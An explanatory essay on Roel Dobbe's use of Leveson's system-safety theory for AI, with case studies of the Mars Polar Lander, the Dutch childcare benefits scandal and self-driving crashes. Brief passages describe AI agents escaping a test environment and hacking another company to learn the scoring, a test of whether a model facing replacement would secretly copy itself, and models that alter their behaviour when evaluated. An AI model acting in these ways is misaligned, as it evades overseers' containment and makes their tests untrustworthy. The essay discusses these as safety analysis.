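# Roel Dobbe on system safety and artificial intelligence

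## Leveson's theory of accidents and Dobbe's use of it

System safety is the branch of engineering that finds, removes and controls hazards across a whole system, from initial design to the end of operation. Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, applies it to artificial intelligence. Here, an AI model is the trained or programmed technical component, such as a program that scores benefit claims for fraud risk. A sociotechnical system includes the AI model and other technology, together with the people and institutions that build, use, govern or are affected by them. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that safety is a property of the sociotechnical system, so design choices about the AI model alone cannot ensure it.

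Dobbe studied control engineering at Delft, took a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social consequences of AI, before returning to Delft. His training in control engineering is relevant because Leveson's theory, which he borrows, treats safety as a control problem.

The theory comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with degrees in mathematics, management and computer science. By the time of her *Safety III* (2020), she had worked in safety engineering for forty years. She entered the field largely by chance, when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called during her first week in a computer science department about a "software safety" problem on a torpedo project. He had already tried several of her colleagues. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011)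 recalls that by about 2000 she thought the field had stalled, because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that did little to reduce accidents. She blamed methods dating from simpler, analogue machines, where accidents mostly began with a part breaking. Her alternative draws on the work of the aerospace engineers who founded system safety in the 1950s, when military aircraft and ballistic missiles were becoming too complex for the older methods.

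### An accident without a broken part

NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander on 3 January 1999. It reached Mars on 3 December, and Easterbrook (2001) notes that no signal came back after the first phase of the descent.

The most likely explanation, which Leveson sets out in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, is that the flight software registered the unfolding of the landing legs as a landing. Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, since thrust after that point could tip the lander over. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. Engineers knew about this, but nobody described it in the software requirements, and the programmers made no allowance for it. When the software began using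 the sensor data at an altitude of 40 metres, it acted on the false signal and shut down the engines. The lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded, which may be why the requirements left out the false signal. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, which was sensible considering the processor alone.

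In her book, Leveson uses the loss as a case in which the legs and the software both performed exactly as specified. The case is slightly less clean than that, because the investigators had little data and could only name the most probable cause. Her own paper on spacecraft accidents also records that the specification required the software to guard against premature touchdown signals, so a strict reader could say that the software did fail a requirement. Her point about remedies still holds, since a sturdier sensor would have produced the same false signal. The specification lacked a statement of how the legs and the engine control would interact, which did not belong to any single component.

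Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. In the engineer's sense, a component fails when it does not meet its specification, and its reliability is the probability that it will meet the specification over a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can establish a valve's reliability on a workbench, but safety is an emergent property. It arises from the interaction of a system's parts, so an engineer cannot determine it by examining any one part alone. Leveson gives the example of an automatic door. In a building, it should open whenever someone requests it, since there may be a fire, but the same behaviour on a moving train could kill passengers.

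### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Besides death and injury, Leveson and Thomas list the loss of a mission, of sensitive information and of customer satisfaction. The stakeholders decide which losses to consider before the analysis starts.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when combined with worst-case surrounding conditions. Leveson writes the relation as a formula:

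hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

The two terms on the left are separate because designers can usually influence only one of them. The engineers of a chemical plant can't control the wind and have little say over where people build houses, but they can influence whether the plant releases toxic gas, so the release is the hazard. The definition also excludes any state that the system must be in to do its job. An aircraft in flight might crash, but flight is not the hazard for air traffic control because aircraft have to fly. The hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation.

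All this depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system, which Leveson calls arbitrary. She advises drawing it around the conditions that the designers can influence. If the system includes the local authority that zones the land around the chemical plant, then the location of the houses is also something to control. Much of Dobbe's argument about AI is for a wider boundary that includes the places where the data originate and the offices where staff act on an AI model's output.

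No tool exists for finding hazards. Leveson says that finding them takes knowledge of the field and subjective judgement, and that stakeholders can only agree or disagree on a set of hazards, because no set is right or wrong. This is a large admission for an engineering method, and it leaves open what happens when the stakeholders disagree.

A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour or interaction that keeps the system out of a hazardous state. Writing one mostly means restating the hazard as a requirement: aircraft must keep the minimum separation, and the lander's engines must stay on until it reaches the surface. Constraints can conflict. For example, train doors must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must also open anywhere in an emergency. Leveson wants designers to find such conflicts early enough to change the design.

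### Who enforces the constraints

A constraint needs a controller to enforce it. Leveson uses this term for a person, program or organisation that acts on a process and receives feedback from it. Under control theory, a controller must meet four conditions.

1. **Goal.** The controller has an aim, which for safety purposes includes the constraints it must enforce.
2. **Action.** It can change the state of the process.
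3. **Observability.** It can find out the state of the process, through sensors, reports or other feedback.
4. **Model.** It has, or contains, a picture of the process: what state the process is in now and how that state can change.

Leveson calls the picture in the fourth condition the process model. A thermostat's process model contains the current temperature, the desired temperature and perhaps a rule or two about heating. An air traffic controller needs a far larger one and keeps part of it in their head. Dobbe uses "process model" for all four conditions together. Leveson's usage is more useful, because a mismatch between the process model and the process is her main explanation for accidents like the lander's. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes that accident as a control loop with this mismatch. The leg sensors sent false feedback, so the process model wrongly showed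 the lander on the ground, which led to the command to stop the engines.

When a controller goes wrong, it does so in one of four ways:

- it does not give a command that safety requires;
- it gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances;
- it gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops a continuing action too soon or keeps it up too long.

Leveson and Thomas describe these four categories as provably complete. They may well be right, but an analyst could still miss instances within the categories.

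Controllers are themselves controlled. A pilot answers to an airline and to air traffic control, and both answer to a regulator. The safety control structure is the whole hierarchy of controllers, from software to legislature, with commands and rules passing down and feedback passing up. Leveson draws one for Ontario's public water supply, where the hazard is public exposure to *E. coli* and other contaminants. The local utility adds chlorine to the water and measures how much remains, which is quick. It also sends samples for analysis, which is slower but more accurate. The province sets the rules, pays the regulators and checks their work. Each level needs its own process model. Utility staff may wrongly believe the chlorine is working, and provincial officials may wrongly believe the utility is testing. Both would be the same kind of error as the one in the lander's software.

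Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include law, insurance, professional culture and the physical shape of a machine, and she does not presume that anyone obeys. She does not insist on government regulation, only that responsibility for each constraint lie somewhere suitable. In her theory, an accident happens when the control structure does not enforce the constraints. She calls the theory STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes.

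### STPA on a microwave oven

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the procedure Leveson built on it for finding hazards before anything goes wrong. Her 2011 book divides it into two steps and takes the hazards and the control diagram as given. The 2018 handbook counts identifying the hazards and drawing the diagram as separate steps, which makes four, and Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, still teaches the same four. Leveson's simplest worked example is a dangerous power source behind a door, with a controller that cuts the power when the door opens, as in a microwave oven.

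**Define the purpose of the analysis.** The loss is injury to a person. The hazard is that someone comes into contact with the energy source, and the constraint is that the power must be off whenever the door is not closed. Leveson specifies "not closed" because "open" would miss the case where the controller has no information about the door.

**Model the control structure.** The oven's controller can send two commands, power on and power off, and a switch reports whether the door is open. The cook opens and closes the door. A fuller diagram would add the manufacturer, the repair shop and the product safety authority, with fault reports going up and recalls coming down.

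**Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst checks each command for the four ways it can go wrong. The controller might not cut the power when the door opens, or it might switch the power on while the door is open. It might also cut the power too late, or switch it on just before the door has fully closed. The fourth way does not apply because an on or off command has no duration, but it would apply to an aircraft's brakes, which can release too soon after landing. Failing to heat food with the door shut is not hazardous, so it stays off the list. Each entry on the list becomes a requirement, such as that the power must go off within a set number of milliseconds of the door opening.

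**Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst asks how each unsafe action could come about. The door switch might jam and keep reporting a closed door, which would leave the controller with a false process model. The signal might arrive late. A programmer might have written "open" instead of the constraint's "not closed", so the controller would do nothing if the signal disappeared. In a separate group of scenarios, the controller sends the right command but the power stays on because a relay has stuck.

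Only some of these scenarios involve a broken part, and the remedies differ. A second switch helps if the first one jams but doesn't correct the programmer's mistake. For such a simple case, Leveson prefers a design that doesn't rely on the controller's judgement, in which the circuit runs through the door so that opening the door breaks the circuit.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison made, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and others, at lower cost. They developed the method, and they refer readers to presentations at workshops on it for details of the comparisons, so the claim needs support from elsewhere.

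### From Leveson's assumptions to Dobbe's lessons

Two earlier papers led Dobbe to the 2022 chapter. "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence", written with Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, had a first version in 2019 and appeared in full in 2021. It concerns what a system should do when the people it affects disagree about that. In 2020, Dobbe and Inioluwa Deborah Raji wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", which tests a well-known research agenda against real accidents. They posted it as a public preprint only some years later. The chapter's manuscript dates from January 2022, and Dobbe published it that year in the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. The proceedings of FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, also include an item by Dobbe with the same title. It is only one page long, the length of an abstract, so the chapter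 is the version to read.

The chapter's seven lessons come from a table in Leveson's book, where she calls them "new assumptions" and sets each one beside the old assumption it should replace. Dobbe renames them the "Leveson Lessons" and keeps her sentences almost unchanged. The new name makes them sound more settled, and Dobbe also states one of them more firmly. Leveson writes that risk "may be best understood" by means other than probabilistic analysis, while Dobbe writes in his summary table that probabilistic methods provide no safety guarantees, which is a different claim and easier to defend.

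| | Leveson's assumption, in brief | What Dobbe wants AI developers to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. | Look for hazards in the whole system around the AI model and design them out there. |
| 2 | Accidents are processes that involve the entire sociotechnical system; a chain of events does not describe them adequately. | Set constraints on people and organisations as well as on software, and assign someone to enforce each. |
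| 3 | There may be better ways to understand and communicate risk than probabilistic analysis. | Write down the goals, actions, feedback and process model, and add fail-safes outside the AI model. |
| 4 | Operator error is a product of the operator's environment. | Keep the expectations of designers, operators and affected people in line, and design so that operators can notice and undo mistakes. |
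| 5 | Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe. | Include the software in the hazard analysis, along with the suppliers and cloud services behind it. |
| 6 | Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, in ways that people can predict and prevent. | Run audits, incident investigations and reporting systems for as long as the system operates. |
| 7 | Blame is the enemy of safety. | Build an organisation in which people can report problems without fear and know how it will judge mistakes. |

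## Why a reliable AI model is not a safe system

Two of the seven lessons separate reliability from safety, lesson 1 in general and lesson 5 for software. Dobbe restated both for policymakers in February 2025, a few days before an AI summit in Paris. The first *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts, had appeared the week before. It covers general-purpose AI, systems that can do many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objected to the report's glossary, which defined the safety of an AI system mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and to its conclusion that no current method can "reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions". In his view, that conclusion concerns reliability because it is about how consistently an AI model behaves.

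His reasons come down to a short argument:

1. Whether a system is safe depends on how its parts interact with each other and with their surroundings.
2. Someone who tests an AI model on its own sees its outputs, but not the people who will use them, the other technology they will feed into, or the conditions of use.
3. Such tests can therefore show how consistently the AI model meets a specification, but they cannot show that a system containing it is safe.

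The argument shows only that tests of an AI model are not enough to establish that a system is safe. It leaves open how much they can contribute. Measuring the toxicity of a gas, for example, doesn't settle whether a chemical plant is safe, but nobody would design the plant without that measurement. Dobbe sometimes makes a stronger claim, as when he writes that technical methods "do not consider safety" at all.

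Dobbe illustrates each half of lesson 1 with an example. High reliability is not sufficient for safety, because people with malicious intent can use an accurate facial recognition system to persecute a group, and better accuracy helps them do it. High reliability is also not necessary. AI models that predict the weather for aviation make mistakes, but crews receive real-time measurements and are trained for sudden changes, so a wrong forecast may cost money without endangering the flight.

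The facial recognition example involves malice, so it is easy to blame the users instead of the technology. Dobbe's 2022 chapter has a better example, an AI model that predicts crime. Developers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a fairness test. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version. Nobody has to intend this, and testing only the outputs would not reveal it. In the weather example, aviation tolerates poor forecasts because the measurements and the crews are dependable, so when an AI model is unreliable, some other part of the system has to make up for it.

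Dobbe's complaint that the field mostly studies reliability has some support. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search in November 2023. Grouped by the risk addressed, the largest share dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels and corrupted inputs. They compare the work on robustness and accuracy to reliability engineering and see the similarity as a sign that AI safety continues an older engineering tradition, whereas on Dobbe's view the similarity is the problem. The review omits most unpublished work and everything since 2023, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, contains the same complaint about current research.

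### The curse of flexibility

According to Lesson 5, reducing implementation errors in software will have little impact on safety. The reason is what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software isn't limited by the strength of materials, as steel structures are, so developers can keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, commercial pressure often leads them to patch the software with another layer instead of revisiting the design. The remaining limit is how much people can understand, and developers can exceed it without noticing.

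According to Leveson, nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the two decades before her 2011 book came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Dobbe attributes much of this to outsourcing, which separates the people who write the software from those who know the physical process, so requirements get lost. General-purpose AI increases this distance because one company trains a model and others build products on it for uses the first company never examined. Dobbe therefore calls generative AI the epitome of the curse of flexibility.

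Leveson's "nearly all" is an expert's judgement, which Dobbe quotes without a count of accidents. The claim is also hard to apply to large language models, because most of their behaviour comes from training rather than code written line by line, which blurs the distinction between a flawed requirement and a coding error. Another difficulty for Dobbe is that, if reliability means meeting a specification, a general-purpose AI model without a complete specification has no well-defined reliability. Developers can measure how often it refuses a certain kind of request or answers a certain kind of question correctly, but each result describes its reliability only at that task.

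Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, is a good test of lesson 5 because it removes implementation errors more thoroughly than testing can. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification.

A proof that software meets its specification covers every input, while testers can try only some. But it assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly, and it can't show that the specification describes what users need. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguish verification, which means checking whether the developers built the system right, from validation, which means checking whether they built the right system. A proof is a form of verification, so it would have helped on the Mars Polar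 Lander only if someone had first written a requirement that dealt with the false signal from the legs.

This fits Leveson's diagnosis, because once the code matches its specification, any remaining mistakes in the software are mainly in the specification. But lesson 5 may understate the value of correct code, because Leveson generalised from accidents, and attackers look for coding errors that might never cause an accident by chance. Nobody can yet give comparable proofs for large AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the methods do not scale to these models, and that such proofs assume the conditions of testing match the conditions of use.

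### Is safe general-purpose AI a contradiction?

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He thinks that for many safety-critical uses, people should avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler AI models, or other solutions, that engineers can analyse as part of a system.

On one reading, the claim follows from Dobbe's premises. A safety claim needs a context, and general-purpose AI has no particular context, so it makes no sense to call it safe. But by the same reasoning, it makes no sense to call it unsafe, or to call a small AI model considered alone either safe or unsafe. This reading therefore gives no reason to prefer simple AI models. Dobbe doesn't keep to it, since the 2022 chapter calls large language models "unsafe by design" without specifying a use.

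Dobbe's advice also depends on his view that people understand large AI models too poorly to state and enforce the constraints that safe use would require. He argues that developers cannot rule out unsafe outputs from such a model, so anyone who uses it must either prevent those outputs from causing harm or reconsider using it.

How far people can understand large AI models is an empirical question, and the answer could change. Bengio and colleagues report that methods for interpreting an AI model's internal computations are uncommon and not known to be competitive with other forms of testing, and that experts disagree considerably about how promising they are. Even if those methods make no progress, people may not need to understand a model to use it safely. In the weather example, pilots don't need to understand how the forecasting model works, because the safeguards are outside it. A hospital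 could try the same approach with a general-purpose AI model that only drafts appointment letters for staff to check. Using a simple AI model doesn't guarantee safety either, since the loop between arrests and crime predictions can arise with quite a simple one.

The argument still supports advising against the use of an inscrutable AI model where people cannot contain its errors from outside. That advice is useful, and Dobbe's wording elsewhere in the reply is close to this, but "oxymoron" is a stronger claim.

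### Dangers that travel with the AI model

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, had reached a similar view a year earlier from a different argument. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that an AI model lacks the information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to open a link to a malicious page. The AI model never sees that page, so if it reliably refused to write phishing emails, it would have to refuse harmless emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of malicious sites.

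Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. And they would keep red teaming, in which testers attack an AI model to find its weaknesses, as an early warning of what real attackers may soon be able to do.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the AI model and others in the system or its context, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Dobbe could accept this, because he wants engineers to work out what the whole system needs and then derive requirements for each component, including the AI model.

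Dangerous capabilities are harder to treat as a matter of system design, because they come with the AI model into any system that uses it. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor played down the help that language models could give to bioterrorists, arguing that the information was already online and that the other steps, including the laboratory work, were the hard part. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann were citing evidence that leading language models surpass experts with doctorates at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. They also report that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. A tester who finds such a capability has learned something relevant to every system that might contain the AI model, even before anyone has analysed those systems.

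This matters most for open-weight AI models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can download and alter them. The developers can't recall the copies and have little control over how people use them. Leveson advises drawing the system boundary around what the designers can influence. For these developers, that boundary would contain mostly the AI model and the decision to publish it, so following her method would still mean working on the AI model. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples from the training data prevented later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training.

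An AI model's propensities carry over to a larger system less well than its capabilities do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability roughly as what an AI model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as what it tends to do. Many tests of propensity describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model how it would act. The same model may behave differently as part of an agent, which combines it with software for using tools and acting over many steps.

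Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a questionnaire that tells an AI model a company is about to replace it and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would instead receive a jumble of lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy, with the replacement mentioned in one email and nothing pointing out the chance to make a copy. They doubt that answers to the questionnaire predict what the agent would do, although they call their evidence preliminary. Their criticism doesn't apply to realistic trials of a complete agent, but those trials already test more than the AI model. Like Dobbe, they say that whether an output causes harm depends on what happens after it.

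If testers get an AI model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it can, but they have shown much less if they fail. Casper and Mindermann treat the worst behaviour found in a test as a lower bound on the worst possible, and they report that some AI models now recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Testing can therefore give good grounds for keeping an AI model out of use, but weaker grounds for calling any system that contains it safe.

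### How much the word "safety" covers

Using facial recognition to persecute people is a safety problem only if safety includes injustice. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how the meaning of "safety" has broadened. They start from the definition used in safety science and industrial standards, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, people now also use the word to cover systemic injustice, human extinction and milder harms such as reduced emotional wellbeing.

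Fearnley and Habli see one benefit of the broader concept in safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify calling a system acceptably safe. The broader concept requires developers to specify which harms they mean. Fearnley and Habli also connect it with growing disputes among people who work on AI safety, and they do not say whether the change is progress overall.

Dobbe counts many things as harm, but his argument from interactions also works with a narrow definition. The destruction of the Mars Polar Lander was a loss of property, which the narrow definition covers, and it probably happened without any part breaking. The facial recognition example does depend on the broader definition. Leveson's definition of loss is also broad, because stakeholders decide what counts. The meaning of "safe" then depends on people who may disagree, a problem Dobbe addresses in his work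 on hard choices.

### Too many contexts to analyse

STPA begins by identifying the losses and controllers of a particular system. No developer could do this for every school, bank and clinic that might use a general-purpose AI model, so the method may seem impossible to apply to such models. Dobbe would take this difficulty as further support for using simpler systems in safety-critical settings.

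A less drastic answer is to divide the work. A hospital can analyse its own use of an AI model, while the developer analyses the training, the release and its own internal use of the model. The hospital would still depend on the developer for information about a product it cannot inspect, which is the kind of distance that lesson 5 warns about. But a developer that uses the model itself has no such excuse for not analysing that use, because it involves only one context and the company controls most of it.

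A developer's own security tests would be such a context, and they could produce a hard case. Suppose a company gives its AI agents a hacking exercise, and the agents get out of the test environment and break into another company's computers to learn how the exercise is scored.

If the agents' interest in the scoring came from the AI model, it might show up in other uses too, and a test that detected it would be valuable. But the agents could do harm outside the test environment only because its isolation failed. That isolation was part of the exercise's design, so testing the AI model alone would not have shown whether the isolation would hold.

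### Uptake in international reports

Dobbe welcomed the mention of system safety at the start of the risk management chapter in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, although the idea did not reach the executive summary. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that effective technical safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, because adoption and implementation vary between developers and places of use. That is close to Dobbe's position, and the edition lists him among its informal reviewers, though the listing doesn't show that he influenced the text. The new edition is further from his position in that it concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition covered.

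Both editions of the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda drawn up by scientists, officials and AI developers, include a short section on system safety with the example of a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its own AI system. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the resulting risk depends "in part" on the company's internal procedures for telling senior leaders and responding. A year later, Casper and Mindermann write "in large part", and add that a company might downplay the discovery to focus on other priorities. They also ask evaluators to document the configuration and environment used in testing, since these may affect the results.

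The 2026 glossary is less encouraging because it defines an AI system as one or more AI models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters, the wording Dobbe had criticised in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* for leaving out people. Both Singapore editions also describe system safety assessment as checking that a critical system still works as intended when people make mistakes or components fail. That is closer to reliability than to safety in Leveson's sense, although both editions also include risks that emerge from interactions with society. Casper and Mindermann report that audits of system and organisational safety are still uncommon, so the agenda has moved further towards Dobbe's view than industry practice has.

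## Feedback, operators and organisations as sources of failure

An AI model can do roughly what its developers intended while the people and rules around it cause great harm. Dobbe's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, according to his 2022 chapter. Many fell into heavy debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and he also links the scandal to divorces and suicides.

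### The benefits scandal as a control problem

The chapter discusses two Dutch systems side by side, and they are easy to confuse. SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a legal instrument for finding fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes by building risk profiles from data. In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down SyRI and its legislation under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court objected that the legislation did not show which objective facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk. The other system was the tax authority's risk classification model. Later in 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this model had played a part in the childcare benefits affair.

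Dobbe applies the four conditions for control to the affair. The authority could act, because the AI model informed its decisions about families. The authority observed families through data it had no legitimate grounds to use, and Dobbe writes that the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. Its understanding of the process left out how a false accusation would affect a family's finances and health. Its goals did not include a constraint against unjustified accusations.

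Dobbe calls this a "sheer lack of a process model". In Leveson's narrower sense the authority did have a process model, but it covered claimants' risk of fraud and little else about them. His entry under observation also concerns legality more than feedback, since an unlawful input can still be informative. It is worse for a controller to receive no correction when it is wrong. Dobbe addresses this when he says that the missing constraint should have included legal protection and due process for people who disputed the verdict. An appeal is feedback in control terms, because a family uses it to tell the authority that its picture of them is mistaken.

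Dobbe thinks analysts would "naturally" have found the hazard if they had included the human side in their model of the process. That is probably true of analysts who set out to look for it. But STPA starts from the losses that stakeholders choose, and an authority preoccupied with fraud might have listed only the money it was losing.

The number of families harmed is still in dispute. About 69,500 parents applied for redress, according to a progress report in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. Compensation paid by the end of 2025 totalled just over €1.7 billion and averaged about €40,400 per recognised parent, according to official answers on the website of the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. These figures imply roughly 42,000 recognised parents. In June 2026, however, the newspaper NRC cited seven sources and internal documents in reporting that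 at least 20,000 compensated parents were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If those sources are right, at most about 22,000 of the recognised parents were victims.

Errors may also have gone the other way. Official answers copied on berthub.eu show that a quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. Either the quick check missed many victims or the full assessment was too generous, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which.

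### Two crashes and the vocabulary of AI safety

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, apply technical terms from AI safety research to real accidents. On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla Model S, driving on "Autopilot", hit a lorry crossing the road near Williston, Florida. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against a bright sky. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, found that the car's automation could not identify a crossing lorry and that Tesla had not designed it to. The car measured the driver's attention by how he handled the steering wheel, which the NTSB considered an ineffective way to keep him engaged.

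On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put an operator in the car to take over in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did.

Raji and Dobbe use "safe interruptibility" to mean a person's ability to override the system, which the Tesla driver had. They use "absent supervision" to mean that the person who should intervene cannot. Uber had provided both an operator and a means of supervising her. The safety features existed in both cases, and the problem was how people used them.

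This stretches the terms. In the technical papers that introduced them, they concern whether an AI model's incentives lead it to learn to resist interruption or to behave differently when nobody is watching. Neither was at issue in the crashes, so the terms would have fitted badly whatever the cause. But the comparison exposes a gap, because neither term describes a driver who has stopped watching a car that usually drives safely on its own. Human factors researchers had studied that problem since at least the 1990s.

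Two details in Raji and Dobbe's paper need correcting. It describes the Tesla driver as "bewildered and terrified", which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's account that he never noticed the trailer. It also gives Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash. Dobbe's 2022 chapter is more accurate on this point. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, whereas Dobbe would begin with her surroundings. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's safety culture.

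### Missing constraints and misleading probabilities

Lesson 2 warns against explaining an accident as a chain of events. In the Tesla crash, the lorry crossed, the car did not detect it, and the driver did not brake. Each event suggests a local repair, such as a better camera or a more careful driver. Dobbe asks which constraints on behaviour were missing and who should have enforced them. He derives two from the NTSB's findings, though the NTSB did not list missing constraints itself. Drivers must not be able to disengage for long periods, and the car must either detect a crossing lorry or restrict its automation to places where missing one would not be dangerous. Tesla could build in both constraints, and a regulator could require them.

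Lesson 2 is useful because investigators tend to stop at a broken part or someone's mistake, and looking for missing constraints takes them further, to the carmaker and the regulator. The lesson is easy to overstate, because saying that a constraint was missing is still a causal claim. It implies that the crash would probably not have happened with the constraint in place. Even *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA as a way to establish possible causal chains between bad outcomes and inadequate control.

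In Lesson 3, Dobbe questions the reliance on probabilities. Developers usually train an AI model by optimising a single quantity, such as its average error. Dobbe objects that this combines many dangerous situations into one number without anyone having listed them. Since a low chance of error does not rule out failure, he would assume that the model will sometimes fail and examine what happens when it does. Raji and Dobbe apply this to the crashes, arguing that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so the failures themselves should have surprised nobody.

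*Unsafe at any AUC* describes another problem, which is that organisations often estimate risk by multiplying small probabilities that individual components will fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a self-driving car misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters and an attentive operator misses one in 100. If the two errors are independent, both occur once in 100,000 encounters. But operators who rarely see the car fail may stop watching. If the operator is looking away half the time, both errors occur about once in 2,000 encounters, fifty times as often, although the car is as reliable as before. Someone who knew how attention declines could correct the calculation, so the example is an objection to using probabilities carelessly, not to using them at all. But usually nobody knows how operators' attention will decline with a new system.

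### Operators and drift

The Uber operator's job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself. According to lesson 4, telling her to concentrate would have done little, because the job would have stayed the same. Dobbe recommends three of Leveson's design principles: operators should have more than one way to reach a safe state, be able to act in small steps with time to see the results, and be able to notice a mistake while they can still undo it. The last principle also applies to office work. If a demand for repayment takes effect only after the family has had a chance to respond, an official can still withdraw it.

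Dobbe is wary of regulation that relies on human oversight, as the European Commission's 2021 proposal for AI rules partly did. He cites critics who fear that such oversight will become a rubber stamp and that frontline staff will take the blame for systems they barely control.

Lesson 6 comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish pioneer of safety research. He concluded that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when pressure to save money dominates, and that investigators often find an accident had been "waiting for its release". Uber's neglect of checks on its operators fits this pattern. A safeguard can lapse without anyone deciding to abolish it, because managers who skip a check and see nothing go wrong have less reason to carry out the next one.

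A system can also become riskier by staying the same while its surroundings change. Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer centre in Houston that spent $62 million over five years on an advisory tool from IBM. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the tool drew on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but those four cases did not change the tool's recommendations. In the end, no doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

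Leveson's claim that people can predict and prevent drift is optimistic. Investigators work backwards from accidents, so they seldom see organisations that drifted without having one. Dobbe's remedies are audits, investigations and reporting systems, and he notes that people avoid reporting when the system is awkward to use, when nobody follows up or when they fear the consequences. The redress programme for the benefits scandal may be a case of failing to follow up. NRC reported that senior officials and politicians ignored several internal warnings that the government was recognising too many parents as victims, which delayed help for the real victims (relayed in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026).

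### Learning without blame

Lesson 7 is that blame is the enemy of safety, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes and the organisation loses the feedback it needs. But the families in the benefits scandal had good reason to want someone held accountable.

Dobbe's answer is the "just culture" of Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former pilot. It depends more on fair procedure than on leniency. An organisation designs a process for dealing with mistakes, keeps it separate from performance reviews, explains how it reaches judgements and allows appeals. It also decides who takes part, including people who know the work, and who chooses them, so that managers cannot simply impose the outcome.

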